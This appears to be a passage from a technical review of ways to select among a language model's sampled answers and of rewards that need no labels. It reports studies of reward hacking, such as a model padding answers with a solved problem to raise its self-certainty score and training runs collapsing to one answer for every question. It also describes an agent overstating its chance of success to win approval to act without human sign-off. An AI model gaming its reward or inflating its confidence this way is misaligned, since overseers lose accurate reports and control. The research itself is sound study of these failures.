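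Jinnai and Honda's training experiment gives indirect evidence that typical responses are too alike. They drew up to 128 responses to each AlpacaFarm instruction and kept the pair with the highest score, which was the sum of the two responses' average similarities to all the samples minus λ times the similarity between the two. They then used OASST to mark the better response in each pair and trained Mistral on these preferences. With λ = 0, the method keeps the two most typical responses. In the piano example these are A and B, and a model learns little from a preference between them. With λ = 1, it keeps B and E, one adequate response and one bad one.

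The Eurus judge compared each trained model with the model before training. The model trained on the most typical pairs won 55.3% of the time, against 57.1% for pairs sampled at random and 60.3% for λ = 1. Eurus's average scores put the three in the same order. Under a second judge, PairRM, the gap between typical and random pairs was only 0.6 points, within the variation between runs. The experiment tests what a model can learn from typical responses, so it does not show that users would find an individual typical response dull.

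## Whether selection without a reward model can be exploited

Selectors without a reward model can be overoptimised, meaning that true quality stalls or falls as selection pushes harder on an imperfect score. Drawing more candidates can therefore make their choices worse, although some internal methods resist this better than a reward model does. The argument that these selectors are immune wrongly assumes that overoptimisation requires an imperfect score that somebody has trained, and that majority voting, self-certainty and the other internal methods have no such score.

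### Whether the score has to be learned

A rule that involves no training can fail in the same way. Suppose a selector returns the longest candidate. The longest of four explanations may well be more complete than a random one, but the longest of 1,000 is probably a response that never ended. Wahi argues that any method of optimising a score can exploit an error in it if the method can produce the responses that the score overrates and then favours them, so one round of best-of-n is enough.

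One cause of overoptimisation depends on training. As Gao and colleagues explained, a reward model gives unreliable scores to responses unlike its training data. A fixed formula such as length avoids this problem because it has no training data, but most internal selectors take their scores from a trained network.

| Selector | What it scores | Where a trained network enters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
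| Majority voting | Number of matching answers | Only in writing the samples | The centre |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding | Average similarity to the other samples | The utility function, if it is an embedding model or trained metric | The centre |
| Universal self-consistency | The model's reading of the consensus | The model's judgement | The centre, if the model counts correctly |
| Perplexity, self-certainty | Token probabilities | The generating model | The highest score |
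| Self-evaluation | The model's verdicts | The model's judgement | The highest score |
| Hidden-state probe | Internal activations | The generating model and the probe | The highest score |

### Highest score or centre

A selector that returns the highest-scoring response becomes more vulnerable to rare errors as the number of samples grows. If 1% of a model's responses to a question have a flaw that the selector scores above everything else, the selector returns a flawed response whenever at least one candidate has the flaw. With n samples, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 8% for 8 samples, 47% for 64 and 99% for 512. Selecting by perplexity has a weakness like this for repetitive text.

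A vote almost never selects a flawed response when only about 1% of responses have the flaw. Even if all the flawed responses give the same answer, five or more of them appear in 64 samples only about once in 2,000 tries, and five votes out of 64 rarely win. Drawing more samples makes the flawed answer even less likely to win.

Suppose the rare 1% are the only correct responses. The vote rejects them just as reliably, while a verifier that always scores a correct response highest finds one 47% of the time with 64 samples. The verifier has to be very accurate, though. If it accepts just 1% of the incorrect responses, about half of the responses it accepts are wrong, because 64 samples contain on average 0.64 correct responses and 0.63 accepted incorrect ones.

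Centring protects against rare errors by ignoring everything rare, good or bad, so it doesn't protect against common errors. If 60% of the responses have the same flaw, the vote will return a response with that flaw, even if the flaw doesn't score well on anything.

Rank-weighted voting lies between a plain vote and choosing the most confident response. On MATH with 64 candidates, Kang and colleagues found that giving confidence a little weight was slightly more accurate than a plain vote, but accuracy fell to 60.02% with a rank-weight exponent of 2 and to 56.70% when the most confident response alone decided.

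### How far selection can move the output

Any selector, whatever its rule, can return a response y only if y is among the n samples. The chance of that is at most n · p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model writes y in one attempt. If q(y) is the probability that the selector returns y, then q(y)/p(y) is at most n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selector's output from the model's ordinary output is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the returned responses, so it is at most log n.

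With 64 samples, the log n bound on best-of-n's divergence is 4.16, and the tighter formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.17. Majority voting can diverge much less. With many samples, it returns a random response that has the model's most likely answer, so its divergence approaches log(1/m), where m is that answer's probability. If m is 45%, the limit is 0.80.

These numbers limit how much the output changes, but a change of a given size can be good or bad. A selector that raises the share of flawed responses from 1% to 47% has the same divergence, about 1.5, as one that raises the share of correct responses by the same amount, if both choose at random within each group. Wahi concludes that distance from the original model is not enough to rank methods by vulnerability, because a small change may lead to a nearby error and a large one may lead to responses that the score rates accurately.

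The bound limits how often a selector can return a rare bad response. If the model writes some disastrous kind of response once in a million attempts, no selector choosing among 64 candidates can return it more than 64 times in a million. The guarantee weakens as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to include rare responses that the selector scores too highly.

### Averaged self-certainty on MATH

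Kang and colleagues report a collapse that involved no reward model. They tried four ways of getting an answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's sampled responses to the MATH test questions. A single response was right about 49% of the time.

| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Answer with the highest total self-certainty | 59.06 | 63.51 |
| Single most self-certain response | 54.63 | 56.70 |
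| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.92 | 32.94 |

The last rule groups the responses by final answer, averages self-certainty within each group and returns the answer with the highest average. With 64 samples, it did far worse than taking one response at random. The 14-point drop is much larger than the worst drop Kang and colleagues saw with a reward model, 2.4 points on CRUXEval-O.

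The likely cause is that one overconfident response can carry a rare answer, and a larger pool contains more rare answers.

A worked example shows the same pattern. Suppose the certainty scores of correct responses are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong responses have mean 0 and the same spread. Five of 8 responses, or 40 of 64, are correct, and every wrong response gives a different answer. With 8 samples, the correct answer has the highest average score about 35% of the time. With 64, its average must exceed the highest score among 24 wrong responses, which happens less than once in 1,000 tries. The single most certain response is correct 79% of the time with 8 samples and 85% with 64, because any of the 40 correct responses can have the top score.

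Real wrong answers sometimes repeat, so the measured fall was smaller. Every row of the table that used self-certainty had the same scores, so the way of combining them caused the collapse. Maximising a weak score is not always harmful. On MATH, choosing the single most certain response became more accurate with more samples, whereas choosing the response with the lowest perplexity became less accurate, falling from 53.34% to 51.96%.

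### Errors in the similarity measure

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding averages over many samples, but averaging cannot remove every error in the utility function. Suppose the function gives

u(h, y) = s(h, y) + b(h)

where s is a fair measure of similarity and b(h) is a bonus that depends only on the candidate h, for example because a trained metric overrates fluent sentences. The average over the n samples is the average of s plus b(h). Random errors in individual comparisons tend to cancel, but the bonus is present in every comparison and survives in full. If the bonuses differ more than the similarities do, MBR decoding becomes a search for the highest bonus.

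A measure can also miss a difference, as word overlap did with the departure times in the ferry example. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to look for weaknesses in COMET, a trained translation metric, and found that it was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. Extra training on artificial examples did not fully fix this. Developers have since released newer versions of COMET, so the result is out of date, but the method is still a good way to find a metric's errors because MBR decoding returns whatever the metric rates highly.

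Exact matching of final answers prevents a response from gaining votes by its wording. The remaining weakness is the definition of a match, which may count programs that all crash as agreeing.

### Biases the model learned in training

Another objection is that the generating model has already learned a reward model's preferences, since developers trained most chat models against one. Suppose a reward model overrated long answers full of bullet points, and the chat model now writes nine answers in ten that way. A selector based on agreement will return an answer in that style almost every time. A model that evaluates its own answers is likely to rate the style highly too, because of the same training.

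Self-certainty may also carry the bias. Kang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training tends to raise self-certainty. If so, training that rewarded a habit would have made the model more certain whenever it follows that habit. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that training on human preferences makes a model's confidence less accurate.

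The objection shows that internal selectors are not independent of reward models, but not that the two are equally exploitable. Selecting by agreement can turn a habit found in 90% of samples into one found in nearly 100% of selected answers, but it doesn't favor the longest answer with the most bullet points, as best-of-n with the original reward model would. The habit is also present before any selection, so a different reward model choosing from the same samples would still see mostly bulleted answers.

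Confidence that the model states in words is easier to inflate than confidence computed from its probabilities. Lovén and colleagues study an agent that reports how likely it is to succeed and may act without human approval only if the report is high enough. Its reward combines accuracy of the report with success at the task:

reward = −w_C · (r − p)² + w_A · q(r) · R

Here r is the reported probability, p is the true one, q(r) is the chance of approval, R is the value of the task, and the two weights set the balance between accuracy and approval. Suppose p is 0.7, the system approves any report of at least 0.8, and both weights and R are 1. An honest report scores 0, because the system blocks the action. A report of 0.8 loses 0.01 for inaccuracy but gains 1 from approval. Best-of-n with this reward therefore favours candidates that overstate their chances. Lovén and colleagues found the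 predicted inflation of reported probabilities in an experiment with 540 configurations of best-of-n, and again with two more families of open models, though they note that one of their estimators exaggerates its size. A selector that returned the candidate with the highest stated confidence would not penalise inaccuracy.

### The same signals as training rewards

Reinforcement learning optimizes a score much harder than selection does. Developers sample responses, score them, adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeat this hundreds of times with the changed model. Selection from 64 candidates rarely finds a response that the model writes less than once in several hundred attempts, but training can gradually make an extremely rare response common. Selection may therefore never reach the flaws in the signals that the results below expose.

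Training a model to be more certain of its own answers does improve accuracy at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 MATH problems. Their method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as its only reward. For comparison, they also trained the model with a reward for matching the correct answer and with a reward for matching the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

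| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with majority agreement as the reward worked as well on maths as training with correct answers. Training with self-certainty did slightly worse on maths but clearly better on the two code benchmarks, although the training included no code. Part of the improvement comes from learning to answer in the expected form. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, because it replied to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% after training with self-certainty.

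Zhao and colleagues also saw the model exploit the reward. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty scores. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. The added text raises the score because the score is an average over all tokens. If 300 tokens of real reasoning average 10 and 300 tokens of easy text average 16, the response scores 13 instead of 10.

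When the model in training computed its own scores, Zhao and colleagues found no sign of such padding. Results from longer training suggest that this only delays the problem. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five rewards that need no labels. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy began to fall after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

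The five rewards failed in different ways that match their biases as selectors. Rewarding the total probability of a response made the answers shorter and shorter. Rewarding low entropy or a high average log-probability led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. Self-certainty and majority agreement took the longest to fail.

#### Where a majority reward leads

With a majority reward, He and colleagues could prove where training ends. Let p be the probability of the majority answer to a question. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, subject to a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

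p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 45%, the probability of the majority answer rises to 69%, 86%, 94% and 98% over four rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but the model still converges to giving the majority answer every time, as long as that answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof and adds that if the answer is wrong, the model will game the reward.

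This training makes the modal-answer ceiling permanent. If the wrong answer starts at 45% and the correct one at 40%, ten samples drawn before training almost always include the correct answer, so a good verifier could find it. After the four rounds above, the correct answer has a probability of 1.6%, and ten samples include it only 15% of the time.

To look for this sharpening on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, this time with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its initial answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

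Training across many questions can go further than the proof predicts, because all the questions share one set of weights. A model earns the full majority reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the same collection of about 17,000 problems that He and colleagues used, with 32 responses per problem. Accuracy on separate test competitions roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same answer to every question.

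Other runs also converged on one answer to different questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model worked out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and then answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every sample gave the same final answer. In one run in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, the same letter became the most likely answer to all 64 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy was 12%.

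No selector could produce this result from an untrained model, since each vote uses only samples for its own question. But the runs do show that agreement is useful evidence only while the model is not rewarded for it. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports an early form of this loss. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 2024 AIME problems with majority rewards, the winning answer's share of the samples grew much faster than in training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Using that share as a measure of confidence would then have overestimated the model's accuracy.

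#### When training on a majority is safe

Collapse depends heavily on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of the 17,000 problems. Accuracy was stable with subsets of 32 and 128 problems, but training on 512 or more ended in gaming. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. This favours test-time training, in which a model trains on the test questions without their answers. When training used the 40 problems of one competition, accuracy rose and stayed up.

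More surprisingly, accuracy on two other competitions improved even when the majority answer was wrong on almost all 32 training problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of majority rewards have a component in common, which may help explain this result. Errors that push the model in different directions on different problems could largely cancel, while a shared error would add up over the batch. Giving the same answer to every question would be an extreme case of a shared error.

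Researchers have tried several ways to keep the gains:

- Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of labelled problems to find the peak.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline with plain majority rewards and more stable results from a method that also takes votes on a rephrased version of each question. A model that gave one fixed answer to everything would still earn the full reward, so rephrasing makes the collapse harder to reach but no less profitable.
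- Gwak and Ritter added a small self-certainty term to the majority reward, too small to lift a minority response above a majority one. After two passes through 30 competition problems, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.03 points higher than with the majority reward alone. They point out that when all the responses agree, the training method rescales the rewards, and the small term then determines the whole update.

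Self-evaluation resisted gaming better in one favourable test. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and used each model's verdicts on its own solutions as the reward. After about 200 steps the verdicts became less accurate, as the model found wrong solutions that it judged correct, but they recovered while true accuracy kept rising. The smaller base model learned with only one of two judging prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version learned with both. Countdown solutions are also unusually easy to check because the judge only has to do the arithmetic, whereas essays and medical answers have no such check.

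### Repairing the reward model instead

If the danger lies in returning the highest-scoring candidate, a reward model can be made safer by steering its selection towards typical candidates. Yu and colleagues do this with pessimistic scoring, which penalises candidates that their small network classifies as unusual. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that pessimistic scoring beats plain best-of-n by a margin that grows with n.

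Their tests on GSM8K with 512 candidates show how much of the repair comes from typicality. A weight of 0 uses only the reward score, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at n = 512 (%) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 79.8 |

The best mixture was about a point better than the penalty alone, so the reward model contributed little. The pattern was stronger on MATH-500, a set of harder problems the small network had not trained on, where the penalty alone did better than the mixture. Between the best n and n = 512, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 8.5% with the reward model, from 12.3% to 10.1% with the mixture and from 13.6% to 11.9% with the penalty alone.

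The penalty compares each candidate with the generator's usual responses, not with the other candidates, so it is not a vote. It also depends on the reward model's internal features. As with MBR decoding, the usefulness of the centre depends on the measure that defines it. When Yu and colleagues used the features of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

A better reward model may not need correcting at these sample sizes. Yu and colleagues mainly used OASST, a general-purpose model trained on chat conversations. In Kang and colleagues' tests, selection with a process reward model trained on maths was still improving on GSM8K at 64 candidates.

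## Combining agreement between samples with reward scores

Developers who already have a reward model can use agreement between samples to limit its mistakes. A reward model often misjudges individual texts, overrating one oddly worded solution and underrating another that reaches the same answer. Adding up the scores of all the candidates that share an answer evens out these mistakes. The scores can also help when the most common answer from the model being sampled is wrong, a problem that drawing more samples doesn't fix. The reward model can counter the vote by giving that answer low scores, but not if it also favours the wrong answer.

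### One question, eight candidates

Suppose a model is asked how many posts a 30-metre fence has if there is a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. The correct answer is 11, but dividing 30 by 3 gives 10. The model writes eight solutions, and a reward model scores each between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Reward scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
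| 11 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Majority voting returns 10, the most common answer, which is wrong. Best-of-n returns 12, because the reward model gave one solution too high a score. Weighted voting returns 11, which has neither the most votes nor the highest single score.

### Weighted voting

Let a_i be the final answer of candidate i and r_i its reward score. Weighted voting gives answer a the total

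S(a) = Σ r_i, summed over the candidates with a_i = a

and returns the answer with the highest total. The weight can also be a confidence score, as in *Compare to Correct* (2026), whose formula has a second factor that can drop low-confidence candidates. *LaSeR* (2025) trains the generating model to score its own response through the probability of a pre-specified token at the end. It reports that weighting the votes by these scores was highly effective on two sets of maths problems.

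Weighted voting depends on where the reward scale has its zero, but best-of-n does not. Subtracting 1 from every score in the fence example leaves the best-of-n choice unchanged, but the totals become −3.10 for 10, −0.80 for 11 and −0.10 for 12, so weighted voting returns 12. Adding 2 to every score instead makes weighted voting return 10, because each vote then adds at least two points, however low its original score. Many reward models produce scores with no natural zero, so a developer has to choose one.

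### A reward term in minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can include the reward by multiplying the similarity of two responses by the reward score of the reference response. When the similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, this is weighted voting again. With a text similarity measure, the rule also applies to code and prose.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues derived a different weight. They looked for the distribution of responses that has the highest expected reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's ordinary output. The solution multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(R(y)/β), where R is the reward score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, but a selector can draw ordinary samples and weight them:

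score(h) = Σ w_i · u(h, y_i), with w_i proportional to exp(R(y_i)/β)

Here u is the utility function and the sum runs over all n samples. A large β makes the weights nearly equal, which gives ordinary MBR decoding. A β close to zero gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring sample, which gives best-of-n. In the fence example, the method returns 12 at β = 0.1, 11 at β = 0.2 or 1, and 10 at β = 2.

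The weights can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. If the highest possible reward is 1, rejection sampling from the target distribution keeps a sample y with probability exp((R(y) − 1)/β). At β = 0.2, these probabilities sum to about 1.5 for the eight fence solutions, which is the expected number of samples kept. An efficient version of the method keeps drawing until this sum reaches a target, so it draws more samples on questions where the reward model gives low scores.

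Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500 and HumanEval, drawing 256 samples per problem. They set β on 500 separate maths questions. Most pairs of generator and reward model worked well with β at 0.1, but the smallest generator, paired with a much stronger reward model, needed 0.001. With that pair, best-of-n did much better than weighted voting on maths, and the new method came close to best-of-n. With the other pairs, the new method mostly matched or slightly beat the better of best-of-n and weighted voting. Its main advantage is therefore that a developer doesn't have to know in advance whether to rely on agreement or reward scores, although choosing β still takes labelled questions.

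The stopping rule worked best when the reward model suited the generator. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, it stopped after one sample on all but the hardest 15% of problems. On HumanEval, the reward model, which was trained on maths, gave programs very low scores, so the rule drew far too many samples.

### Regularised best-of-n

Open-ended responses have no final answers to group. Jinnai and colleagues instead add each candidate's closeness to the other samples to its reward score and return the candidate y with the highest value of

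R(x, y) + β · (1/n) · Σ u(y, y_i)

where x is the prompt and the second term is the average similarity that MBR decoding maximises. With β = 0 the rule is best-of-n, and with a very large β it is MBR decoding. If similarity in the fence example means having the same answer, the rule returns 12 for β below 0.4, 11 for β between 0.4 and 4, and 10 above that. Unlike weighted voting, it ignores the reward scores of the neighbours, so four poor solutions support each other as fully as four good ones would.

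Adding average similarity to the reward score keeps the choice close to what the model usually writes. Training methods commonly do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but for a single response that depends only on how improbable its exact wording is, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different responses. For one prompt, the divergences of 128 sampled responses ranged from 627 to 5,870. Jinnai and colleagues found that a penalty based on this divergence failed to improve on best-of-n in most cases. Average similarity corresponds instead to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability in the samples must move to reach the chosen response, with similar texts counted as close together.

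They tested the rule on AlpacaFarm, helpfulness, and harmlessness prompts, with responses from two models. They used three reward models to select responses and Eurus, a stronger one, to evaluate them. The rule beat both best-of-n and MBR decoding in most settings. Its chosen responses scored lower than best-of-n's on the selecting reward model but higher on Eurus, as one would expect if best-of-n had been exploiting errors in the weaker model.

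Jinnai and colleagues also used the chosen responses as training data. They paired each one with the response that had the lowest reward and trained the model to prefer the chosen one. Over three runs, the resulting models averaged higher Eurus scores than models trained on responses chosen by best-of-n.

Jinnai and colleagues picked β by trying many values on 1,000 development prompts per dataset. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 20. For one reward model it was always 20, the highest value they tried, so the true optimum may be higher. Part of the spread probably arises because reward models score on different scales. They later found that about ten development prompts were enough to beat best-of-n. Tuning β requires only recalculating the formula, not new training, but it does require a trusted judge.

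#### The 2025 re-evaluation

Ichihara and colleagues included this rule in their test of MBR decoding against best-of-n, with the same five reward models and Eurus as the judge. Each table cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the regularised choice won against best-of-n.

| Reward model | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 50.6 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| SteamSHP-Large | 50.2 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
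| SteamSHP-XL | 49.0 | 50.1 | 57.1 |
| PairRM | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

Ten of the 15 results are above 50%, but most by very little. The large gain is with SteamSHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, where the reward model's ranking of responses had a correlation of only 0.09 with the judge's. MBR decoding alone won 57.4% of its comparisons there, so the mixture did better than either method alone. RM-Mistral-7B's rankings were much closer to the judge's (correlations of 0.60 to 0.75), and regularisation gave no gain with that model. The regularisation term therefore protects against a poor reward model but adds little to a good one.

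Ichihara and colleagues also explained why regularisation might help. For a variant that picks responses at random with optimised probabilities, they showed that adding the term is equivalent to preparing for the worst error the reward model could make within certain limits. This result does not cover the rule in the table, which does not choose at random. The random variant beat best-of-n between 49.5% and 51.2% of the time, and a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence lost badly. The paper's simple length adjustment did better than the similarity term in nine of the 15 settings, so some of the gain from similarity may come from avoiding very short responses.

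### Majority of the Bests

With an imperfect reward model, best-of-n gives different answers on different runs. Rakhsha and colleagues describe a maths question that Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 30% of single attempts. Best-of-n raised this figure, but it stayed below 80% even with a large n. Among 500 such questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175. If the correct answer to such a question is the one best-of-n is most likely to select, returning that answer is more reliable than running best-of-n once.

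The direct way to find the most likely winner is to run best-of-n many times and vote on the results, but every run would need new samples. Their method, Majority of the Bests, reuses one set of n samples:

1. Draw m of the n samples at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that a sample can appear more than once.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring sample in the draw.
3. Repeat this many times (10,000 is usually enough) and return the answer recorded most often.

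The repetitions only compare scores that already exist, so they take almost no computation. In the fence example, the probabilities can be worked out exactly. The answer 12 wins whenever its one solution is drawn, 10 wins only when all m draws land on its four solutions, and 11 wins otherwise.

| m | 10 wins | 11 wins | 12 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 52% | 41% |
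| 8 | Under 1% | 34% | 66% |

When each draw contains one sample (m = 1), the method is majority voting. With m = n, the top-scoring sample appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins each draw it appears in, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the estimate becomes accurate if m grows with n but becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. Setting m to the square root of n works well, as does automatically choosing the m at which the winners' shares change least from one size to the next. The method uses only the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect.

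They tested three generators with two reward models on five benchmarks, using 128 samples per question, and report an improvement over best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives the accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The standard errors are about one point.

| Selector | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro maths | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
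| Best-of-n | 63.95 | 66.10 | 49.00 | 80.95 | 77.70 |
| Majority voting | 66.40 | 65.60 | 52.50 | 80.40 | 76.20 |
| Weighted voting | 67.45 | 64.35 | 53.10 | 81.25 | 54.90 |
| Majority of the Bests, automatic m | 69.95 | 69.30 | 56.45 | 82.85 | 77.40 |

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, weighted voting scored more than 20 points below both of the methods it combines. Negative reward scores are a likely cause, because an answer with many negative scores gets a very low total and loses to an answer that few samples gave. When the reward scale suits it, weighted voting is competitive with Majority of the Bests, which scored between 0 and 2.5 points higher on MATH-500 across all six pairs of generator and reward model.

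### The best weights for votes and scores

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the ideal weight of a vote. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability q and spreads its errors evenly over the other m − 1 possible answers (m here counts answers, not draws). Suppose also that the samples are independent given the correct answer, and that the reward score depends only on the response it rates. The most probable answer is then the one with the highest total of

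w_i = log [P(r_i | correct) / P(r_i | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)]

Each vote's weight is the sum of two terms. The first compares how often correct and wrong responses get the score r_i. The second is the same for every vote on a question and grows with the model's reliability, q. With q = 0.4 and five possible answers, the second term is 0.98. A score that is twice as common among correct responses adds 0.69, giving a weight of 1.67. A score that is ten times as common among wrong responses subtracts 2.30, giving a weight of −1.32, so the vote counts against its own answer.

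Adding up raw scores can let a wrong answer win just because many poor solutions repeat it, and negative weights correct this flaw. If ten solutions to the fence problem had said 10, with the same average score of 0.225, their total would be 2.25 and the wrong answer would beat 11. Negative weights fall on responses with low scores, so a selector that uses them is following the reward model. Shu mistakenly reads them as votes against the reward model and looks for a reason why it might be wrong so often.

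Nobody knows these probabilities for a new question. Kuang and colleagues estimated them from labelled questions and also tried two simpler formulas with one adjustable constant b. The better one was

w = log[r / (1 − r)] − log[b / (1 − b)]

which is positive for scores above b and negative below it. They tested 35 pairs of five generators and seven process reward models, choosing b for each pair on 1,000 questions from MATH and testing on others. The table gives average accuracy over the five generators, with 32 samples per question, for the five reward models they report in detail.

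| Process reward model | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Raw weighted voting | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Majority voting doesn't use the reward model, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. In the last row it differs for two generators, which suggests different samples or a copying error. The numbers in that row are therefore comparable only with each other.

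Over all 35 pairs, calibrated weights matched raw weighted voting with about 37% of the samples on MATH and 21% on MATH-500. The more detailed estimate of the ideal formula did worse than the one-constant version. It requires estimating the model's reliability on each question, and those estimates were off by more than 0.2 on average for most reward models. Calibration carried over at least modestly between subjects. When constants were chosen on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on the others, accuracy averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for raw weighted voting and 57.0% for best-of-n.

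### When the mixture does worse than its better half

Raw weighted voting did worse than best-of-n with both of the strongest reward models in the table. With Skywork and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, best-of-n reached 66.1%, voting 57.1% and the weighted vote 61.5%. When one signal is much better than the other, a fixed mixture of the two performs somewhere between them. Calibration removes most of this loss. In the 25 pairs reported in detail, the calibrated vote was worse than the better of voting and best-of-n in only five, and by at most 0.6 points.

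Best-of-n also does better when correct answers are rare but easy to recognise. Rakhsha and colleagues found that Majority of the Bests lost the most by using smaller draws on questions where the generator was weak and the reward model accurate, because best-of-n gains from every additional sample on those questions. A mixture also fails when its most likely winner is wrong, because it then returns that answer consistently, whereas plain best-of-n would sometimes pick a correct one.

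A reward model or judge with good overall accuracy can still harm a vote if it fails on the questions where the vote is close. Shu's formula for replacing one of seven votes with a verifier's verdict shows why. If s₃ and s₄ are the shares of the close cases that have three and four correct votes, and a₃ and a₄ are the verifier's accuracy on each kind, the change in accuracy on close cases is

(4/7) · [s₃ · a₃ − s₄ · (1 − a₄)]

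Adding a verifier's verdict to the vote can only help on a question with three correct votes, where the majority is wrong, and can only hurt on one with four. When GPT-4o-mini checked DeepSeek's answers, 38 of the 51 close cases already had a correct majority, so most of its mistakes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In a small test on code, GPT-4.1-mini was right about 87% of the time overall, nearly the same as the model it was checking, but in only 5 of the 14 close cases. Adding its verdict lowered accuracy in those cases by 24.5 points, though the size of the loss is uncertain because the cases came from only nine problems. Developers should therefore measure a verifier's accuracy on the questions where the samples disagree before adding it to a vote.
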